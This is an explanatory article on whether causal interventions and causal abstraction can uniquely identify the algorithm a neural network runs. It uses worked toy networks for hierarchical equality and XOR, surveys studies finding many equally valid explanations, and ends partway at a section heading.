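# Can Interventions Identify the Algorithm a Neural Network Runs?

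## What would it mean for a network to implement one algorithm?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the numbers in those operations, so a network can solve a task well without anyone knowing how. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability look inside a trained network for an algorithm, meaning a procedure with named steps that a person can follow, and offer that algorithm as an explanation of the network's behaviour.

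Much of the evidence that a network implements a particular algorithm comes from experiments on the network's internals. A researcher can read every internal quantity of a network exactly, change any of them and see how the output changes, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. If the changes have the effects the algorithm predicts, the researcher concludes that the network implements it. How much that conclusion rules out depends on what "implements" means. Many researchers take their definition from causal abstraction, a theory of when one causal system counts as a simplified description of another.

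### A task, an algorithm and a network

The standard example is a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four items, and the answer is yes if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. So the answer is yes for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but no for (A, B, C, C). Psychologists have long used versions of the task with children and animals, because solving it seems to require comparing relations and not just objects.

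One natural algorithm is to compare the first two items, compare the last two, and then compare the results. Researchers make this precise by writing it as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. Here the variables are the inputs $A_1$ to $A_4$, two intermediate variables $B_1$ and $B_2$, and the output $C$. $B_1$ is 1 if $A_1 = A_2$ and 0 otherwise, $B_2$ does the same for $A_3$ and $A_4$, and $C$ is 1 if $B_1 = B_2$. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) considers two other algorithms. One computes only the left-hand equality first and does everything else in a single last step. The other copies the first item and does all the comparisons in the last step. All three algorithms solve the task perfectly, so the network's answers alone are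 not enough to distinguish them.

A network is also a causal model, but with far more variables. Each layer is a list of numbers, one activation per neuron, computed from the activations of the layer before. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as $H_1 = f_1(X)$, $H_2 = f_2(H_1)$, $Y = f_3(H_2)$, and notes that it is deterministic, so the same input and the same change to its internals always produce the same activations and output.

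Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, supply a network for hierarchical equality that is small enough to follow by hand. Its inputs $x_1$ to $x_4$ are zeros and ones. It uses the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The first hidden layer has four neurons:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3)$$

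The second hidden layer combines them:

$$g_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4),\quad g_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_3+h_4-h_1-h_2),\quad g_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2),\quad g_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_3+h_4)$$

and the output is

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(g_1+g_2-0.99\,g_3-0.99\,g_4)$$

An output of 0 means yes and a positive output means no. The sum $h_1+h_2$ is 0 when the first two items are equal and 1 when they differ, and $h_3+h_4$ does the same for the last two. If exactly one pair differs, $y$ is $1-0.99=0.01$, so the answer is no. If both differ, the bracket comes to $-1.98$, ReLU turns it into 0, and the answer is yes. (The paper prints the last two weights as $+0.99$, evidently a slip, since the network would then answer no whenever both pairs differ. In *Causal Abstraction* (2025), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues build a larger network of the same design, and their output formula has the minus signs.)

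### Interventions

An intervention sets an internal variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run. If $B_2$ is held at 1 in the algorithm, $A_3$ and $A_4$ no longer affect the answer, which then depends only on the first pair. A researcher can fix $h_3$ or any other activation in the network in the same way. The crudest intervention sets a neuron to zero, or removes a whole component, to check whether the behaviour disappears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats this as a test of whether the network needs a component. The test doesn't show what the component computes.

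An interchange intervention is more informative. It uses two inputs, the base and the source. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the activations of interest, then runs it on the base with those activations replaced by the recorded values and the rest of the network computing as usual. The researcher can do the same in the algorithm by setting $B_1$ to its value on the source and computing everything else from the base. Because the inserted activations come from a real run, they carry whatever the network stores there about the source, and the algorithm's output can serve as a definite prediction of the network's output.

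To compare the two, we need to know which part of the network corresponds to $B_1$. An alignment map supplies that correspondence by re-expressing a layer's activations in new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. The map is an invertible function, so the change of coordinates loses no information and the researcher can convert an altered state back into ordinary activations. Each variable also needs a rule for reading its value off its coordinates. In the hand-built network, the alignment map can leave the activations unchanged. Neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ stand for $B_1$, which reads as 1 when their activations are equal, and $h_3$ and $h_4$ stand for $B_2$ in the same way. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the algorithm.

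Take (1, 1, 0, 1) as the base and (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source, and transfer $B_1$.

| Run | $h_1,h_2,h_3,h_4$ | $g_1,g_2,g_3,g_4$ | $y$ | Network's answer | Algorithm: $B_1,B_2,C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no | 1, 0, 0 |
| Source (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no | 0, 1, 0 |
| Base, with $h_1,h_2$ from the source | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes | 0, 0, 1 |

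The network answers no in both ordinary runs. Only the last pair differs in the base input, and only the first in the source input. The algorithm predicts yes for the mixture, which has two pairs marked as different, and the network answers yes. No input in the experiment had two differing pairs, so the network could not have produced this result by responding to either input as a whole.

### When the two levels agree

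Causal abstraction is the relation that holds when interventions on an algorithm and the matching interventions on a network always give matching results. Write $\tau$ for the translation from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and $\omega$ for the translation from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. With $\mathrm{Run}(N_i)$ for the state that network $N$ reaches under intervention $i$, the condition that Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt is

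$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)\big)=\mathrm{Run}\big(A_{\omega(i)}\big)\quad\text{for every permitted intervention } i.$$

On the left side, we intervene on the network and then translate the result, while on the right side we translate the intervention and then run the algorithm $A$. If both sides always give the same state, $A$ correctly describes, at its own level of detail, everything that happens in the network and everything that would happen under intervention.

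How demanding the condition is depends on the kind of translation one permits. In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own set of neurons, and no two sets overlap. The hand-built network meets this standard because its designers gave each comparison its own pair of neurons. Trained networks are rarely organized this way. A single neuron often helps represent several things at once, and a variable may be spread over many neurons.

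Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty using a network that computes the logical "and" of two inputs. Its hidden neurons are $h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2$ and $h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$, which is the input vector rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs true when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. The proposed algorithm stores the first input in $V_1$ and the second in $V_2$, and returns true if both are true. If $V_1$ corresponds to $h_1$, an interchange with base (0, 1) and source (1, 1) should yield true. But the network takes $h_1 = 0.60$ from the source and keeps $h_2 = 0.94$ from the base, and their sum of 1.54 yields false. The result changes if the hidden layer is rotated back by 20 degrees before the interchange. The new coordinates are the two inputs, so the interchange produces (1, 1), and rotating this forward again gives a sum of 1.88, which yields true. The algorithm failed the first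 test only because of the choice of coordinates.

A distributed abstraction allows for this. An alignment map re-expresses each layer's activations in new coordinates, and the algorithm's variables correspond to separate groups of these coordinates instead of groups of neurons. Any leftover coordinates form a remainder, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as a subspace for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour. Every constructive abstraction is a distributed one whose alignment map changes nothing, so the distributed standard is more lenient.

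How lenient the definition of causal abstraction is depends on which alignment maps count. Researchers usually allow only rotations or similar linear maps because of the linear representation hypothesis, the view that networks store each variable in a linear subspace of a layer's activations, meaning along one direction or a combination of a few. If the hypothesis is true, a rotation can always align a variable's directions with some of the coordinates. The definition does not include this hypothesis, however, and researchers disagree about how far trained networks conform to it.

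Experiments relax the standard further by limiting which interventions have to match. The hand-built network shows why. No input makes $h_1$ and $h_2$ positive together, since $x_1-x_2$ and $x_2-x_1$ cannot both exceed 0, but a researcher can still force both neurons to 3. The two activations are then equal, which translates to $B_1 = 1$. If the last two items in the base match, the algorithm outputs yes, but the network computes $6 - 0.99\times 6 = 0.06$ and outputs no. The abstraction still holds if one leaves such unreachable activations without a translation, which Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition permits.

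*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "input-restricted distributed abstraction" for the relation that researchers normally test in practice. It allows researchers to insert only values that the network or the algorithm produces on some input, possibly with other such interventions already in place. It is weaker than the full distributed relation because it doesn't constrain the network in states that these interventions never reach, so a map that passes the test can still fail when someone sets the activations to other values.

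### Measuring the fit and searching for it

As *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) observes, causal abstraction is all or nothing, which makes it awkward for explanations that are partly right. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. For a single variable $V$ and a finite set of inputs $\mathcal X$,

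$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal X|^2}\sum_{b\in\mathcal X}\sum_{s\in\mathcal X}\mathbf 1\big[N_{V\leftarrow s}(b)=A_{V\leftarrow s}(b)\big],$$

where $N_{V\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's answer on base $b$ once the coordinates for $V$ hold their values from source $s$, and $A_{V\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's answer after the same exchange. The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. When several variables each receive a value from a source of their own, the sum runs over all the sources as well.

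The hand-built network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 combinations of base and source for $B_1$. All 256 match, so IIA is exactly 1. They match because the second hidden layer uses $h_1$ and $h_2$ only through their sum, which depends only on whether the first two items differ. If the source is always the same as the base, the exchange changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy on the task.

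Two features of the measure affect what it can prove. It compares only outputs, whereas the commuting condition compares the algorithm's whole state, including intermediate variables. Researchers also estimate it from a random sample, because networks of realistic size have too many combinations to try them all.

Computing IIA requires an alignment map, and for a trained network nobody knows one in advance. Earlier work tried out groups of neurons one after another. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns the map by gradient descent, the same method of small repeated corrections that trains networks. The researcher first fixes an algorithm, a layer, and the number of coordinates that each variable will get. The algorithm then generates the training data: for many combinations of base and source it works out what the answer should be after the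 exchange. For each combination, DAS carries the layer's activations for both inputs into the new coordinates, copies the coordinates for $V$ from source to base, carries the mixture back, and lets the network finish. In symbols, with $\phi$ for the alignment map and $h_b$, $h_s$ for the layer's activations on base and source, the network continues from

$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_s)_V,\;\phi(h_b)_{\text{rest}}\big).$$

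A loss function measures how far the resulting answer is from the algorithm's, and gradient descent adjusts $\phi$ to reduce that distance. The network's weights stay frozen, so any improvement comes from changes to the map.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to small ReLU networks trained to solve hierarchical equality perfectly. Guessing would give an IIA of about 0.50. With 16 neurons per layer and eight coordinates for each variable, the algorithm with both equalities reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer. Testing groups of neurons directly gave at most 0.60, and forcing the learned map back onto individual neurons gave 0.73. With DAS, the algorithm's IIA dropped to 0.57 in the second layer and 0.50 in the third. The algorithm that copies the first item never rose much above chance in any layer.

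From the first-layer result they concluded that the network "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm". The scores strongly favour that algorithm over copying the first item. But a perfect score establishes only that some rotation makes the algorithm fit, while "truly" suggests that no rival would have fitted as well.

### One explanation or several

DAS starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for where the network might implement it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this strategy "what-then-where". Its results can only be as good as the list of candidates. No systematic method exists for making that list, so researchers usually propose a few algorithms by hand.

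The opposite strategy, "where-then-what", starts from the network. A researcher first looks for a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that is supposed to produce the behaviour, and then asks what its components compute. The researcher usually checks the circuit by measuring its error, the share of inputs on which the circuit running alone gives a different answer from the full network. To interpret the circuit, the researcher looks, for each neuron, for a step of an algorithm, such as a logic gate, that is consistent with the neuron's activations given what the neurons before it represent.

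Even the hand-built network has more than one circuit with zero error. If we delete $g_3$ and $g_4$ along with their connections, the output becomes $g_1+g_2$, which is 0 when the inputs are equal in both pairs or different in both pairs, and 1 otherwise. This smaller circuit gives the right answer on all 16 inputs, as do the two circuits that drop only $g_3$ or only $g_4$. All four circuits contain the same two comparisons in the first hidden layer, so the choice between them matters little here, but the criterion gives no way to choose.

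Méloux and colleagues call the missing property identifiability, a term from statistics. A statistical model is identifiable if, under its assumptions, the data determine its parameters uniquely. A model whose predictions depend only on the sum of two parameters is not identifiable, because parameter values of 3 and 4 give the same predictions as 2 and 5, and more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards for validity.

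Two explanations are incompatible only if they concern the same behaviour at the same level of detail and differ in either the algorithm or its location in the network. The left-equality algorithm shows why the level of detail matters. In one of the wider networks that Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested, it scored 0.99 in the first layer, the same as the algorithm with both equalities. These results don't conflict, because the left-equality algorithm is the fuller algorithm with $B_2$ removed and the last step comparing $A_3$ with $A_4$ directly.

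A genuinely different algorithm compares the first item with the third and the second with the fourth, then compares the results. When the items are zeros and ones, it agrees with the original algorithm on all 16 inputs, because both output yes exactly when the number of ones is even. But its intermediate steps differ, so a network running it would have to represent different facts about the input.

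Interventions can exclude this rival in the hand-built network. The inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both leave every hidden neuron at 0, so they are interchangeable as sources. The rival must distinguish them, because the first and third items are equal in one and different in the other. No alignment map can distinguish identical activations, so the rival's IIA must fall below 1.

The exclusion works because this network discards information about its input. Trained networks may retain much more, and the evidence about them is less encouraging. Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched very small trained networks and nearly always found several incompatible explanations that passed. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, an unrestricted alignment map can make almost any algorithm fit.

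This matters because people seldom want an algorithm only as a summary of the tests it has passed. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a child who succeeds at hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If the child has learned to judge sameness within each pair and then compare the judgements, it should also succeed with arrows pointing up or down, provided it can tell the arrows apart. Failure would suggest that the internal state taken to mean "same" had meant it only for faces. A claim that a network has learned a general procedure leads to similar predictions, and these differ between rival algorithms. Given (A, A, B, C), the original algorithm returns no, because only the first pair matches. The rival returns yes, because A differs from B and A differs from C. An experimenter who had tested only zeros and ones, using standards that both algorithms met, would have no grounds for expecting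 one answer over the other.

Excluding every rival algorithm on the tested inputs would still not show what the network does on other inputs. The hand-built network implements its algorithm perfectly on zeros and ones, but its neurons accept any number. On (0, 1, 0, 1000), both pairs differ, so the correct answer is yes. The network computes $999 - 0.99\times 1001$, which is about 8, and outputs no.

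## How many explanations fit one small network?

Nobody can check every possible explanation of a network of useful size. Méloux and colleagues therefore used networks with a few neurons per layer and a task with only four possible inputs, so that they could list the candidate explanations, test each one and count how many passed. The task is exclusive or (XOR), in which the network receives two values, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and answers yes if exactly one is 1.

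Méloux and colleagues examined two research strategies and found that neither led to a single explanation. When they looked for a circuit first, more than one circuit reproduced the network's behaviour, and a circuit could have more than one interpretation. When they started from an algorithm, more than one algorithm aligned with the network, and an algorithm could fit in more than one place.

### The two searches

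The circuit-first search runs each subset of a network's neurons and connections on its own and keeps those that make no errors. In the XOR network, 85 circuits passed. The search then interprets each of these circuits by matching its neurons to logic gates such as AND (yes if both inputs are yes) and OR (yes if at least one is). The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

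For the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues wrote down just two algorithms for XOR. They tried ways of assigning the network's neurons to each algorithm's variables and scored every assignment by interchange intervention accuracy. They found 159 assignments that scored a perfect 1 and were minimal, meaning that they used no more neurons than they needed.

These 159 explanations had passed the kind of intervention that researchers normally rely on to rule out false ones. Someone who found one of them could have reported a perfect score without learning that 158 others had the same score. But the list contained only two algorithms, so the explanations must differ mostly in where they place an algorithm in the network rather than in which algorithm they propose. At least one of the two algorithms fits the network in 80 or more places.

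### Two circuits that both pass

A network small enough to work through by hand shows how incompatible circuits can pass the same test. It has four hidden neurons:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b),\quad h_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$$

Its output is

$$y=\tfrac12\big[(h_1-2h_2)+(h_3+h_4)\big],$$

and it answers yes if $y$ exceeds 0.25.

| Input $(a,b)$ | $h_1,h_2,h_3,h_4$ | $h_1-2h_2$ | $h_3+h_4$ | $y$ | Answer |
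|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

The network computes XOR twice. Neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$, the sum circuit, add the inputs and subtract 2 if both are 1. Neurons $h_3$ and $h_4$, the difference circuit, detect whether one input is larger than the other. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* builds an XOR gate out of ReLU neurons using the same formula as the difference circuit.

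If a researcher deletes $h_3$ and $h_4$, the output is 0.5 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise, so the remaining sum circuit gets all four answers right. If the researcher deletes $h_1$ and $h_2$ instead, the remaining difference circuit also gets all four right. The two circuits share no neurons and use different formulas. One researcher could therefore report that the network counts its inputs and another that it compares them, and the circuit test would support both.

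Interchange interventions refute both reports. With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, transferring $h_1$ changes it from 1 to 0. If the network used only the sum circuit, it would now answer no, because $h_1-2h_2$ is 0. But the difference circuit still contributes 0.5, so the network answers yes. Transferring $h_3$ between the same inputs refutes the report that the network uses only the difference circuit. That circuit alone would now give 0, but the network again outputs 0.5 and answers yes.

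A third description, which has one variable for each circuit's result and returns yes if either result is yes, is consistent with the interventions. For any base and source, transferring $h_1$ and $h_2$ together gives the answer that this description predicts, and so does transferring $h_3$ and $h_4$ together. Interventions improve on the circuit test here because they show that the first two descriptions were incomplete and support one that includes both.

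### What it means to run a circuit alone

A circuit can't run alone, because the neurons that receive its signals also take input from the rest of the network. The experimenter has to replace the missing activations with something, most simply zeros. In the hand-built network, zeros happen to be harmless. Both $h_3$ and $h_4$ are 0 when the inputs are equal, so replacing them with zeros fixes the difference circuit's result at no. This has no effect on the other circuit's result, because the network outputs yes if either result is yes.

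Whether a circuit passes the test depends on the values chosen for the units outside it. If we hold $h_3$ and $h_4$ at the values they take on (1, 0), they add 0.5 to every output. The network then returns yes for all four inputs, so the sum circuit fails on two of them. If we instead raise the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75, the full network still computes XOR, but it returns yes only when both circuits' results are yes. Each circuit then fails when the other is set to zero and passes when the other is held at its values for (1, 0).

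The choice matters in language models too. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in the small model Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to help it answer two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The activations barely varied between questions. They typically differed from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. The model depended on a nearly constant signal, and there was no evidence that the neurons carried information about any particular city.

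### Real rivals and near-duplicates

A large count of passing explanations can exaggerate the disagreement among them. The hand-built network has 16 subsets of hidden neurons, and six of them compute XOR when the experimenter sets the rest to zero:

- the sum circuit $\{h_1,h_2\}$, by itself, with $h_3$, with $h_4$, or with both
- the difference circuit $\{h_3,h_4\}$, by itself or with $h_2$

Only two of the six have no unnecessary neurons. Each of the other four is one of those two plus extra parts. Counting connections separately would lengthen the list. For example, keeping $h_3$ but cutting its connection from $a$ leaves a neuron that is always 0, which gives a formally different circuit that performs the same computation.

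The 85 circuits that Méloux and colleagues found probably include many relatives of this sort. A blog post, *comparing across possible worlds*, describes the same pattern in another tiny trained network. Its experiments transferred either a whole circuit or everything outside it from one input to another. Several circuits tied for the top score on tests of whether the circuit was sufficient and necessary for the answer. One set of neurons scored highest on a test of what the rest of the network could do without it. However, every version of that circuit that kept the same neurons and cut different connections got the same score, so the experiments didn't settle which connections belong in the circuit.

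Finding several interpretations of one circuit is even easier. In the difference circuit, $h_3$ and $h_4$ are never both 1, because $a-b$ and $b-a$ can't both be positive. If we read each neuron as yes when it is active, the output could be an OR gate or an XOR gate, which differ only when both inputs are yes. We could also read either neuron as yes when it is silent, so that $h_3$ represents "not ($a$ and not $b$)", and change the output gate to match. There are two ways to read each neuron and two possible gates for each combination of readings, so this circuit has eight interpretations.

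Most of those eight descriptions differ only in wording. Only the choice between OR and XOR changes any prediction, and only under intervention. If the difference circuit runs alone on the base input (1, 0) and $h_4$ is replaced with its value from (0, 1), both neurons are active and $y$ is 1. The answer is then yes, which fits OR and rules out XOR. A consistency check on ordinary inputs never produces this combination, so it can't distinguish OR from XOR.

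The appendix to the paper by Méloux and colleagues lists 24 interpretations of a single circuit, many of which differ only on gate inputs that never occur. The average of 535.8 is therefore poor evidence that people would give hundreds of substantially different accounts of how the network works, and better evidence that the consistency check is too weak to identify a gate uniquely.

The 159 assignments are harder to dismiss because they passed interventions, but they may also include duplicates. If a network computes a variable in one layer and passes it unchanged to the next, an assignment to either layer can score perfectly, and both are correct. They still count as two explanations under the location-based definition of incompatibility.

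### One set of neurons, two algorithms

In other cases the competing explanations are different algorithms that use the same neurons. *Paper Spotlight* (2025), a blog post about the work of Méloux and colleagues, describes an XOR network with three hidden neurons whose values are almost exactly 0 or 1. Neuron $k_1$ copies the input $a$, $k_2$ copies the input $b$, and $k_3$ is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The network outputs yes if $k_1+k_2-2k_3$ exceeds ½.

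The post imagines two students who interpret this network differently, though both derivations are correct. Alice looks at $k_1-k_3$, which is 1 for "$a$ but not $b$", and at $k_2-k_3$, which is 1 for "$b$ but not $a$". The output rule requires these two quantities to add up to more than ½, so she concludes that the last step is OR. Bob looks at $1-k_3$, which is 1 for "not both", and at $k_1+k_2-k_3$, which is 1 for "at least one". The same rule requires his two quantities to add up to more than 1½, so he concludes that the last step is AND.

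Interchange interventions don't show which of the two algorithms the network runs. Alice can choose coordinates for the hidden layer in which her two quantities are separate and the third coordinate has no effect on the output. If she transfers one quantity from a source and leaves the other as it was, the network outputs yes exactly when at least one of them is 1. She gets the predicted output for all 16 combinations of base and source, whichever quantity she transfers. Bob can do the same with his quantities, and the network outputs yes exactly when both are 1. Each algorithm therefore has an IIA of 1.

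Neither student's experiment is evidence against the other's algorithm. Suppose Alice takes (0, 1) as the base and transfers her first quantity from (1, 0). Both of her quantities are now 1, and the neurons are at $k_1=1$, $k_2=1$, $k_3=0$, a state that no input produces. In that state, Bob's second quantity is $1+1-0=2$. His variable has only the values 0 and 1, so his algorithm makes no prediction that Alice's experiment could refute. Similarly, some of Bob's transfers give Alice a quantity of $-1$.

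This non-uniqueness is stronger than that of the four-neuron network. Each explanation of that network left out neurons that affected the answer, and an intervention revealed the omission. Alice and Bob both account for all the activity that affects the output, but they divide it up differently.

### Larger layers, more tasks and different training

The XOR network is typical in having many explanations. Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many networks with different layer widths. As the width rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal assignment.

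This growth comes partly from the larger number of candidates. Two neighbouring layers of width 2 have four connections between them, and there are 16 ways to choose which to keep. At width 5 there are 25 connections and more than 33 million ways. The number of passing circuits can therefore rise steeply even while the share of candidates that pass falls. The number matters more than the share to a researcher who wants the only correct explanation, because a test that rejects 99.9% of 33 million candidates still leaves 33,000.

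*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports a follow-up on small networks trained on logical tasks, where wider hidden layers again led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Task complexity also strongly predicted the number of circuits. On simpler tasks, the networks tended to collapse to one causal pathway, surrounded by an increasing number of redundant circuits. A network can therefore have many circuits but a single underlying route from input to output, which is another reason not to treat the number of circuits as the number of mechanisms.

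Méloux and colleagues found that the ambiguity remained when they trained one network to compute several gates at once. Such training might be expected to reduce it, because a network of fixed size that has more to do has less spare capacity for computing the same thing twice, and each neuron has to serve more purposes. The ambiguity also remained when they added noise during training and when they trained for longer by lowering the loss cutoff, the level of error at which training stops. A lower cutoff means the network fits its task more closely, so incomplete training doesn't fully explain the ambiguity.

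They also tried a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Searching the whole network exhaustively was infeasible, so they searched only the last layers and found 3,209 circuits that passed. This only partly extends the result from logic gates to natural images. The earlier layers had already reduced the image to a few numbers, so the last layers may have had little left to compute, and many small circuits can succeed when that is the case.

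### Why the counts are lower bounds

These exhaustive searches give exact counts, but only of the explanations their rules allow, and the rules exclude many. XOR can be built from gates in infinitely many ways, and the algorithm-first search considered only two. Including more algorithms could have raised the count of 159 but not lowered it.

The assignments also had to use whole neurons, since an exhaustive search requires a finite number of candidates. Such a search would miss both Alice's and Bob's algorithms, because $k_3$ enters into both of Alice's quantities and both of Bob's. Finding them requires a change of coordinates, and infinitely many are possible.

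Logic gates are also a restricted vocabulary. In the sum circuit, $h_1$ takes three values, 0, 1 and 2. A logical reading has to merge two of them, for instance by treating 1 and 2 as "at least one". A search over gates therefore misses the more natural description, that $h_1$ counts the inputs that are on.

A count can thus both understate how many descriptions would pass and overstate how many really disagree. The evidence that there is more than one serious rival is much stronger than the evidence for any particular number.

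### From toy networks to language models

The XOR results refute the general claim that a perfect IIA guarantees a unique explanation, even though they come from a toy network. They don't establish how common the problem is in larger networks. XOR has only four inputs, so a candidate that answers at random has a one in 16 chance of getting them all right. A language task with thousands of different prompts eliminates far more candidates, but there are also far more candidates in a language model.

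In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for rival circuits in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They note that their circuits, unlike those in the toy networks, consist of connections between large components rather than between single neurons. The model's main task was to identify the right name in a sentence, such as the recipient when one of two people gives something to the other. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, and each solved the task perfectly with everything else set to zero.

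Over 20 searches without the penalty, 6,560 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 20 appeared in every circuit. With the penalty, 7,382 appeared in at least one and only 11 in every circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that no single circuit should be called the mechanism for the task.

Further tests by Chen and colleagues complicate this conclusion. The 11 connections that the circuits had in common solved the task more than 90% of the time when run alone, and just three of them solved it 86.7% of the time. Removing these three from the original circuits cut average accuracy to 52.3%, close to guessing. A new search that excluded the three found no circuit that scored above 80%. Chen and colleagues found good circuits without them only when they split the task into its two sentence patterns and searched for a circuit for each. Two circuits can therefore share very few connections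 and yet both depend on those few, so a small overlap is weak evidence of different algorithms.

Results from other work on language models are also mixed. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task and found that the structurally different ones were functionally interchangeable, whereas *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not.

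A second experiment by Yavuz came closest to the exhaustive method of the toy studies. It used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, then to his enemy, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone. This often made the model favour the first step's answer ("Simba") over the final answer ("Scar"). Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12, and sometimes found two subsets with no neurons in common that could each change the model's preference. Among the questions where replacing all 12 changed the preference, this happened for 3 of 10 in one model, 7 of 10 in a second and 7 of 8 in a third.

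This looks like the pair of circuits in the hand-built network, and the arithmetic is similar. The neurons' effects roughly added up, and the preference changed once their total was large enough, so different groups of neurons could each be enough to change it. Consistent with this, separate subsets appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a slight preference to overcome and in 4 of the 13 where the preference was strong, although Yavuz chose the dividing line between slight and strong after seeing some of the results. Two separate groups of neurons that can each change an answer may be running different algorithms, as the sum and difference circuits do, or they may be contributing to the same step of one algorithm.

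## Why does almost any algorithm fit when the alignment map is unrestricted?

Alice and Bob found two algorithms in one hidden layer by choosing different coordinates for it. Their coordinates only add and subtract the neurons' activations and a constant, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function as an alignment map. Sutter and colleagues proved that, with this much freedom, nearly every algorithm that gives the network's answers also passes every interchange intervention.

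Their Theorem 1 states that any algorithm $A$ is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of any neural network $N$ if the two together meet five assumptions. This means there is an alignment map under which the network gives the answer $A$ predicts after every interchange intervention, including interventions whose values come from runs that already included an intervention. With this map, IIA is exactly 1.

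### The five assumptions

1. *The inputs are countable.* One could write all the possible inputs in a numbered list, even if the list never ended. Texts qualify, since each is a finite string from a finite vocabulary, and so do digital images.
2. *No layer loses information about the input.* Two different inputs never produce the same activations, at any layer.
3. *Every output is reachable from every layer.* For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network strictly prefer that answer to all others. No input has to produce that setting.
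4. *The algorithm fits inside the network.* Each variable can have a coordinate of its own, in an earlier layer than any variable that depends on it, and every layer has at least one coordinate to spare.
5. *The network solves the task.* It gives the correct answer on every input.

The fourth assumption is the only one that limits the algorithm's size. An algorithm with ten intermediate steps, each depending on the one before, doesn't fit in a network with three hidden layers. This limit matters less for larger networks, which have room for more algorithms and are the ones people most want to explain.

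The fifth assumption limits the theorem to algorithms that compute the same function as the network. The paper counts something as an algorithm for a task only if it gives the task's correct answers, so if the network gives them too, the two agree on every input. The theorem therefore doesn't match a network trained on XOR with an algorithm for AND, since these give different outputs on (1, 0) even without an intervention. Sutter and colleagues write in their abstract that "any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm", and *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same words, but it would be more accurate to say that any network that meets the assumptions can be mapped to any algorithm that computes the same function and fits in its layers.

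That still covers all the sensible ways of computing the function and many absurd ones. It covers exactly the cases that interventions are supposed to settle, where several algorithms give the same answers and differ only in their intermediate steps.

### A map for XOR

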